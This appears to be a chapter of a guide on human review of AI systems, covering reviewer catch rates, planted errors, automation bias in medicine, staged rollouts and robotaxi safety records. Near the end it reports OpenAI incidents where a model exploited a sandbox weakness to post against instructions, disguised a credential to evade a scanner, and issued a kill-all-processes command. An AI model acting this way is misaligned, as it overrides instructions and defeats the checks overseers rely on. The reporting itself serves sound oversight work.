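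The maker can also use the records to correct the scope statement. If most rejections marked "missing information" concern machines without a digital manual, the maker can exclude those machines until it has scanned their manuals.

### What the review is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine reasons to involve a person in an automated decision in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). These include correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons to those affected, slowing the process down and having someone to hold responsible. They argue that nobody can judge whether the person improves the system without knowing which of these purposes the person is meant to serve.

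One example of review as a safeguard comes from Michigan, where software called MIDAS searched for fraud in unemployment claims. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, and if nobody answered, it began taking money from wages and tax refunds without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the effect of review. The 44% error rate also shows that a bad system can remain far from acceptable even with review.

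Other deployers review mainly to learn, as Airbnb did. Reviewing to learn stops fewer errors in the same hours. If the appliance maker spends 10 hours a day on the 400 least certain replies, it stops about 25 errors. If it reviews 400 random replies instead, it stops only about 8, but it gets a fair estimate of the error rate and a test set that resembles real use.

Review can also shift blame to the reviewer, deliberately or not. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A person absorbs the blame for a system they had limited control over, and the technology keeps its reputation. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and the instrument they relied on instead was misleading, but early headlines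 blamed human error.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The local police chief soon suggested Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's original automatic braking was disabled in self-driving mode.

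Elish's argument concerns public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States. She doesn't claim that operators are blameless or that they always take the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer, not the technicians. A few chosen accidents can't show how common the pattern is, but they give a reason to ask, of any review step, whether the reviewer has the information, time and authority to prevent an error.

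| Main purpose | Which outputs | When | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | The most dangerous and least certain | Before they take effect, if possible | Time, evidence and the power to reject |
| Learning | A random sample, including outputs that look right | Afterwards is usually enough | A way to record reasons and settle disagreements |
| Accountability | Decisions that someone may want to contest | Before they take effect | Authority to change the decision, and a record of what they saw |

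The third row can be legitimate, because a customer whose claim is refused may want a named person to explain why. The arrangement becomes a moral crumple zone if the maker puts an employee's name on 300 decisions a day and gives them 90 seconds for each.

Manheim and Homewood propose a short written record for every form of supervision, stating what risk the supervision addresses, what conditions it depends on, how it can fail and when someone will reassess it. The deployer can add who is responsible for any remaining errors. Utah's draft agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating its service, and leaves harmed patients free to seek legal remedies from the company.

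For the appliance maker, the formula predicts 18 released errors a day under full review. Each of the seven reviewers would therefore wrongly approve two or three replies a day while performing as well as expected. If the maker disciplined them for each error, they would have good reason to reject sound replies and hide mistakes the maker needs to know about. The maker should accept responsibility for those 18 errors before launch or pay for better review.

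## Measuring how many errors the reviewers catch

The released-errors formula uses a catch rate, which the invented appliance maker has so far assumed to be 70%. The company can't get the true rate from its review records, because they contain only the errors that reviewers noticed. Suppose the reviewers correct 20 of the 2,000 drafts they read in a day. They could have caught nearly all the errors in those drafts or only a small fraction of them.

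| Per day (invented) | Good assistant, attentive reviewers | Poor assistant, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 25 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Corrections | 20 | 20 |
| Errors released | 5 | 80 |

If corrections fell from 40 a day to 20, the assistant might have improved, or the reviewers might have grown tired and started missing errors. A manager who wrongly assumed the assistant had improved might send half the reviewers back to other work. To tell which has happened, the maker needs some errors that it knows about independently of the reviewers.

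### Planted errors

The maker can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting some in their queue. A technician takes customer questions that have already been answered, writes replies with a wrong part number or warranty date, and mixes them in with the real ones. The software blocks the planted replies from being sent. The catch rate is the share of planted replies that reviewers correct or reject for the right reason.

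If reviewers find 70 of 100 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 70%. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, and going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 79%. If the reviewers also corrected 42 real errors a day, there were probably about 42 / 0.7 = 60 a day, of which 18 got through. With a catch rate of 79%, about 11 would have got through, and with 61%, about 27. Planting 400 errors would halve the width of the interval.

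Reviewers can have a high overall catch rate and still miss many errors of one type, so the maker should plant several types of error and count them separately. This requires planting more errors in total, because a small sample of one type gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers find 18 of 25 wrong warranty dates, their true catch rate for that type could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 86%.

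Planted errors should also be rare, because people search harder when they expect to find something. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of mammograms that contained unusually many cancers. They found a much larger share of the cancers than the original screening had, but also raised more false alarms. The two settings differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that reviewers tested on a batch in which a third of the drafts are wrong may catch a larger share of errors than they do in normal work. Ten planted errors a day would give the appliance maker 100 in ten days and raise the share of faulty drafts only from 3% to about 3.5%.

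### Second readers and reading times

Planted errors include only mistakes somebody thought to invent. To estimate the catch rate on real errors, the maker can have a second reviewer read the same drafts without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. If the second reviewer finds 40 errors and the first caught 30 of them, the first reviewer's estimated catch rate is 75%.

This calculation assumes that the two readers' misses are unrelated, but some errors are harder for everyone to catch. Suppose that half of a day's 60 errors are easy and each reader catches 95% of them, while the other half are hard and each reader catches 45%. Each reader's true catch rate is 70%. But the first reader will have caught about 33 of the 42 errors that the second reader finds, which gives an estimate of 79%. A technician with the manual and plenty of time would therefore make a better second reader than another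 employee in a hurry.

Blind second review also takes much longer. At an error rate of 3%, a second reader who catches 70% of errors has to read about 4,800 drafts to find 100 errors. At 90 seconds each, that takes 119 hours, while reviewers can check 100 drafts with planted errors in two and a half hours. The maker could use planted errors all the time and a second reader occasionally, to find the kinds of mistake the technician did not think of.

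The time spent on each item is easy to record. If an employee approves a 200-word reply in three seconds, they haven't read it. Longer times are harder to interpret. In the mammogram study, the average reading time fell from 21 seconds without AI to 13 with it. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found, fell by 7%, but specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, rose by 28%. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which reading took longer with AI (72 seconds) than without it (63 seconds). A sudden drop in one reviewer's times doesn't prove carelessness, but it is a reason to plant more errors in that person's queue.

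### Fatigue or earned trust

The same ambiguity arises with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For a long time, it asked users by default to approve each action, such as running a command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic's explanation is that developers approve by reflex because they face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, often in the middle of other work. Also, 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

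A more favourable reading is that users have learned what the agent does well. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces an earlier Anthropic study, which describes the spread of automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust". Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with a rise from 5% to about 9% according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. They may have moved from approving each step (a human in the loop) to watching for trouble (a human on the loop).

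The rise in automatic approval is weak evidence for either reading. Anthropic notes that some users may have been changing a default they never liked. People who lost trust in the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would leave the users who trusted it in the count.

A later Anthropic study planted an error to test whether people were reading. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding exercise and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Approving the command did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

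The decline during a session fits fatigue better than earned trust, since a good record with harmless commands is no reason to accept a plainly dangerous command. However, the testers had less to lose than a developer working on their own project, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most.

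The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers had refused six of the 116 it let through. They would have refused about 16 of the 116 if their misses were unrelated to the software's, so some commands seem to have been hard for both to catch. Adding this kind of human review to the automatic check would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

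However, when the agent presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39% of the time. They may reject a plan over taste rather than an error, but they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve.

### Doctors with faulty advice

In medical experiments, researchers have planted errors in AI advice to see whether doctors notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's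 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors who received sound AI suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors scored lower with faulty advice than they would have with none.

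In an earlier 2025 study, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four drafts contained serious errors. One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and the average doctor missed two thirds of them, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor corrected all four.

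Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, many doctors must have edited a draft and left the error in it. A deployer that treats edits as evidence of careful review would have counted these cases as successes. The doctors' own impressions were also a poor guide, since 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts safe to use. This study had no comparison without AI either, and some doctors writing from scratch might also have missed the child's condition.

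Researchers had found the same tendency before language models came into wide use. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign each of 50 mammograms to a standard category that guides the next steps in care. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
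|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. There were only five of them. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* later tested nine readers on brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from 30 readings, so the two experiments don't settle how much protection experience gives.

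In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats evidence from single or simulated studies as a signal that needs confirmation, and concludes that it doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. The suggestions in these experiments were also wrong in 22% to 50% of the test cases. Where errors are rarer, reviewers may be less alert and catch a smaller share, although responsibility for a real patient could make them more careful. A deployer therefore has to measure its own catch rate rather than rely on one from these studies.

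### When review lowers accuracy

Reviewers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. The invented assistant gets 1,940 of its 2,000 daily drafts right. If reviewers catch 42 of the 60 errors but spoil 1% of the right drafts, customers receive 18 + 19 = 37 wrong replies, fewer than the 60 they would receive without review. If reviewers spoil 3%, customers receive 18 + 58 = 76, more than with no review. The maker can measure how often reviewers spoil right drafts by mixing in drafts that a technician has already confirmed as right.

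The balance depends largely on whether the person or the system is better at the task. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They express the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. A g of −0.5 means the combination did worse by half a standard deviation.

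| People and AI together, compared with | Average g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 |

The last figure is not clearly different from zero, though it is clearly different from the one above it. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are directly relevant to human review.

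Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from one earlier study. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI alone. Their accuracy at classifying pictures of birds rose from 81% to 90% when they worked with the AI. The researchers hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

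The pattern has persisted with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. The human checks on the agents' work were also small. Sánchez describes a trial with the same pattern, in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

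A reviewer may be well worth having even when the AI is more accurate on average, because an employee who spoils a few replies about filters might also stop the one that would have started a fire. The results are a reason to direct reviewers to the questions on which they have knowledge the system lacks.

### The operator in Uber's test car

Some reviewers have almost nothing to correct for hours, and then have only seconds to act. The operator of an Uber test car was in this position on the night of 18 March 2018, when the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

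The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had designed the car to rely on the operator for emergency braking. The operator had been looking down for about a third of the drive, while her phone streamed a television programme, and she looked up about a second before the crash.

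The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency. Automation complacency is the loss of attention in someone who monitors a system that rarely fails. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. A camera recorded the operator's face, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

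A company can't plant hazards on a public road, so it has to use the share of time that operators spend looking ahead as a proxy for the catch rate. Uber already had the video it needed to calculate that share. By doing so, it could have learned that the last safeguard was unreliable before anyone had to depend on it, though this would not have fixed the software.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

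In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, such as recognising and overriding bad advice. The requirement then makes things worse, he argues, because an agency can defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it, and blame shifts from the agency and the vendor to that person.

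The experiments with doctors support the first step and also cast doubt on training as an easy remedy for automation bias. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to stay aware of this bias, but 20 hours of instruction did not prevent it in the Pakistani trial.

The second step depends on what would happen without the algorithm. If officials would otherwise decide alone, the meta-analyses suggest that a person with an AI system usually does better than a person alone, even if that person is poor at catching the system's errors. But those results are averages for accuracy in experiments, so they don't show that a particular benefits algorithm is fair, or that a government should use one at all.

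Green would still allow human oversight in some cases, but he wants agencies first to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should be able to examine that case and reject it before the agency goes ahead. A measured catch rate is the sort of evidence he asks for. If a hospital found that its doctors missed two thirds of planted errors, it could no longer present their review as an adequate safeguard, and would have to improve it or stop relying on it.

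### Evidence for the remedies

Doctors in one randomised trial scored higher when they were given a general accuracy figure for the model and warnings about doubtful advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 doctors trained in AI, again with errors in three of six suggestions, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. One group first saw how accurate the model was on a standard test. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, based on the average judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these aids (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the general figure and the traffic light. The warnings may work less well on errors that all the models share.

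Some evidence supports giving reviewers fewer, better-chosen cases. Sánchez reports on a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, in which software scored each mammogram for risk and the score determined whether one radiologist or two read it. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard double reading. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common. The radiologists also saw the software's marks on the images, so the choice of cases may not account for the whole gain. For language models, the drop in refusals after 50 prompts suggests that a lighter load is sensible, but Anthropic compared its testers with software, not with people who saw fewer prompts.

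A reviewer can also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The deployer can then measure how often people abandon a right answer for a wrong one, which isn't possible from the final decision alone. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology residents gave for changing their first reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's. Some said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. These answers don't show that judging first protects people from bad advice. That would require a comparison with reviewers who saw the AI's answer from the start. Judging first also takes away much of the time the AI saves, because an employee who has already written a reply hardly needs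 the AI's draft. The appliance maker could reserve the method for short judgements, such as whether a machine is safe to keep using.

None of these experiments tested rotation, in which reviewers change tasks before their attention fades. Two reasons to try it are the decline over a coding session and the risk that people may lose skills they no longer use. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterward, though a simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. If the appliance maker's reviewers spent part of each day answering customers without drafts, they would change tasks and stay in practice.

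These studies also did not test feedback, but it is easy to add to planted errors. Airport baggage scanners insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and notify the screener afterwards. The maker could similarly tell some employees about each planted error after their review, then compare their catch rate with that of employees who aren't told. With 400 planted errors in each group, a rise from 70% to 80% would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

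## Deciding when to widen the context or reduce the review

If the launch goes well, the deployer will want to expand what the system does and reduce human review. In a staged rollout, the deployer does this in steps, each giving the system more users or more freedom, and takes each step only after the system has met that step's condition.

A deployer can widen four things: who uses the system, which tasks it does, how much it does without approval, and where it operates. It should change one at a time. If the invented appliance maker opened its assistant to all customers and let it book repairs in the same week, and complaints then doubled, it wouldn't know which change to undo. Before launch, it could write a plan like this:

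| What widens (invented) | Condition | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Users: from a tenth of website visitors to all of them | Technicians find at most 3% of a random sample of drafts wrong | Send the other visitors to employees again |
| Autonomy: replies on cleaning and error codes go out without prior review | No serious error in 43,000 reviewed replies, and reviewers catch at least 70% of planted serious errors | Hold these replies for review again |
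| Tasks: the assistant books repair visits | A silent run in which its bookings match those of employees | Remove its permission to book, and phone customers with open bookings |
| Places: the Irish website, which has its own warranty terms | A new test set based on the Irish terms | Take the assistant off that website |

As with a silent run, the maker should write down the conditions for widening the context or reducing the review before it has results. *Statement 35*, part of an Australian government standard for AI systems, requires agencies to plan a phased rollout. It suggests starting with some users, or splitting traffic between the old and new versions, so that staff find faults before they affect everyone.

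Giving an agent more autonomy largely means giving it more permissions. Ngo and colleagues observe that a tool's potential for harm generally grows with the scope of its permissions. A hospital could therefore let an agent read one patient's records first, then let it propose changes that a person must approve, and only later let it make some changes without approval.

The maker also needs to test whether it can return to full review, which takes 50 hours of reviewing a day. If the seven reviewers have moved to other jobs, switching the review back on only creates a queue. The maker could rehearse the switch one afternoon and time how long customers wait.

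### How much a clean record proves

Suppose reviewers have read 3,000 of the assistant's replies without finding a serious error, which the maker defines as one that could injure someone or cost a customer the price of a machine. They corrected plenty of smaller mistakes along the way. The calculation behind the maker's 299 refund tests works for any number of cases. If p is the true rate of serious errors and n the number of independent replies, this equation gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

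(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 3,000 replies, it gives a serious error rate of at most about 0.1%, or two serious errors in a day's 2,000 replies.

That assumes the reviewers would have noticed every serious error. If they catch 70%, they see errors at a rate of only 0.7p, so the limit becomes 3 / (0.7 × 3,000), or about 0.14%, which is nearly three errors a day. The maker should use the catch rate for serious errors, which it can measure by planting some. If that rate is 50%, the limit is four a day.

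| To show that serious errors are rarer than | Clean replies needed if reviewers catch everything | If they catch 70% | Days of full review at 2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 430 | Less than 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,300 | About 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 43,000 | About 21 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 430,000 | About 214 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower, but a short record with no errors found rules out little. In Utah's pilot of automatic prescription renewals, physicians were to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Even if they found no serious errors and missed none, the true rate of serious errors in a class could still be as high as 1.2%, or 120 in 10,000 renewals.

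If the reviewers find a serious error, the maker should finish the count and accept a weaker conclusion. With one error in n replies, the upper limit on the error rate is about 4.7/n, so 3,000 replies would give a limit of 0.16% before any correction for missed errors. A maker that instead restarts the count after every error will eventually reach 3,000 replies without one. An assistant that makes a serious error once in 1,000 replies has only a 5% chance of getting through any particular 3,000 without an error, but with unlimited restarts it would succeed after about 19,000 replies on average, which is less than ten days of traffic.

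The rule also assumes that the replies are independent. If the 3,000 replies come from 600 conversations, and an assistant that misidentifies the machine in its first reply stays wrong in the next four, the evidence is closer to 600 cases than to 3,000. With 600 cases, the limit would be 0.5%.

Finally, the result applies only to the same system and the same mix of questions. If the maker counted its replies in summer, perhaps 30 of the 3,000 concerned frozen hoses. For those questions alone, the rule gives a limit of 10% on the error rate, and in January they may be among the most common. The same problem arises with a new group of users, such as people who bought their machines second-hand. If the new task is booking repairs, the maker has no cases to count, and a clean record on manuals and error codes puts no limit on how often the assistant will book the wrong one.

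### Miles without a death

For very rare harms, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same calculation for self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 1.09 × 100 million) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

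Waymo's robotaxis had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, according to company figures in *Waymo* (Chowdhry, 2026). Even a record with no deaths over that distance would therefore not have been enough. Companies have to count more frequent events, such as injuries, and argue that deaths fall along with them. They also update their software repeatedly, so a different system drove the early miles than the one on the road today.

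### How Waymo and Tesla took people out of their cars

Waymo widened its cars' operating context slowly. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how the company begins in a new area with trials on closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020 but kept public rides off freeways for another five years.

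Waymo also published results as the miles accumulated. *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues) reported no injuries in the first million miles without a driver. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as three per million miles. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) covered the 7.14 million miles driven by October 2023 and reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles. That is only about three crashes, so the estimate was rough.

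In a later study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with human drivers on 11 types of crash over 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes the study as peer-reviewed and reports 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections. Waymo's own researchers did all three studies, but the Los Angeles Times' analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), also found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year, because there were more cars. A deployer that widens access should expect the number of errors to rise even while the error rate falls.

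Tesla moved faster. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) reports that it launched its service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human observer in the front seat of each. By January 2026 it was counting miles without an observer on board. In September it began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. A day later, the US road safety regulator NHTSA said it was evaluating the rollout, according to Stanciuc's *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (2026).

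Much less evidence is available on Tesla. The company claims no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article that AI wrote and people edited. The rule of three gives an upper limit of almost one injury per million miles, more than twice the rate that Waymo had measured by October 2023, though the two companies may not count injuries in the same way. Tesla reasonably excludes miles with a safety monitor on board, because the monitor may have prevented crashes, but the remaining miles are few and come from slow streets. The 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's file had a median speed of 1 mile per hour, and none happened on a highway. Tesla withheld as confidential its descriptions of four further Cybercab crashes, in which a test driver was at the wheel.

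Both companies kept remote staff available, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays the car news site Electrek, explains how their roles differ. Tesla's remote operators can drive the car, and five of its reported collisions happened after an operator had taken over. All the stated speeds were under 10 miles per hour. Tesla doesn't disclose how often operators take over, so outsiders can't tell whether five is a high number. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff only advise the software, which can reject the advice. Trained staff may also move a blocked car forward at up to 2 miles per hour, but Waymo said they had never done so outside training. A claim that a system works "without a driver" should therefore include how often remote staff help it.

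### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo uses human benchmarks for surface streets in its public safety data, so that record was not evidence of how safe its cars would be on freeways. When Waymo widened the context to include freeways, a new kind of fault appeared.

Waymo opened freeway rides in California in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 after its cars had driven into construction zones, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In June, it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It resumed the rides in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

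On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. To return to them, Waymo must supply evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. A week later it filed two recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its vehicles according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed lanes when The Straits Times reported on the recalls in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

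Waymo was able to withdraw from freeways while keeping its service on other streets and continuing freeway tests with specialists at the wheel. It reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. But whatever evidence it had relied on in July did not show that the fault was gone.

Something similar may have happened with school buses. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they could pass buses stopped with red lights flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the software fix had worked, since most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If so, later changes may have solved the problem, but the company had declared it solved months too early. Before resuming,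 a deployer that has fixed a fault should count how often the system has handled that particular situation correctly, because miles driven without encountering a school bus don't show whether the fix works.

### OpenAI's stages and a paused model

AI developers also widen access in steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal use and external release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, computing environments that limit what a model can reach. Employees who use a model internally can give it access to the wider internet, the company's messages and its code, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. At that stage, OpenAI depends more on real-time monitoring and on the model's tendency to respect limits. After external release, users may try to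 misuse the model.

OpenAI has also built a central control that can stop a research job's further outputs within 35 seconds of someone giving the order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so it works even if the researchers never built their own stop mechanism.

An earlier case shows why internal use needs its own stage. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI gave some employees access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had stopped. In one exercise, its instructions were to post its results only on Slack, the company's message service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on the website GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then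 posted on GitHub. In another case, when a scanner blocked it from using an access credential, it split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together later.

None of OpenAI's tests before deployment had caught this behaviour. The company paused internal access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long jobs, and it added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI recreated a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

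OpenAI could reverse this staged rollout, and did. The evidence for restoring access is harder to assess, because OpenAI gives neither the number of recreated cases nor the number of sessions since, so nobody can apply the rule of three. One of the "low-severity" actions was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on the machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. A stricter reviewer would have rated its severity by the damage it could have done.

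Limiting a model to internal use also doesn't confine the harm to the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compares the risk to a test flight crashing onto people who weren't on board. He was referring to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

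Tests remain useful for deciding which model may advance. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about what a test is meant to measure respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what OpenAI had expected. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in use, so the scores helped to rank models even though they were not accurate estimates of how often each one would misbehave. To estimate that rate, a deployer needs observations from the current stage.

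### Meta's moderators

Meta is shifting decisions about which posts break its rules from people to language models. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models replaced about half of human moderation requests in 2025. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

The company says that in tests since March its models have made 13% fewer errors than people when enforcing its policies, and have caught 10% more real violations. An employee objects that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Both can be true, because the models could make 13% fewer errors on average and still do much worse in one language or on satire. The Decoder gives no breakdown. People also made mistakes, so examples of wrongly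 removed posts don't show that the models are worse. Separate error rates by language and type of content would be better evidence.

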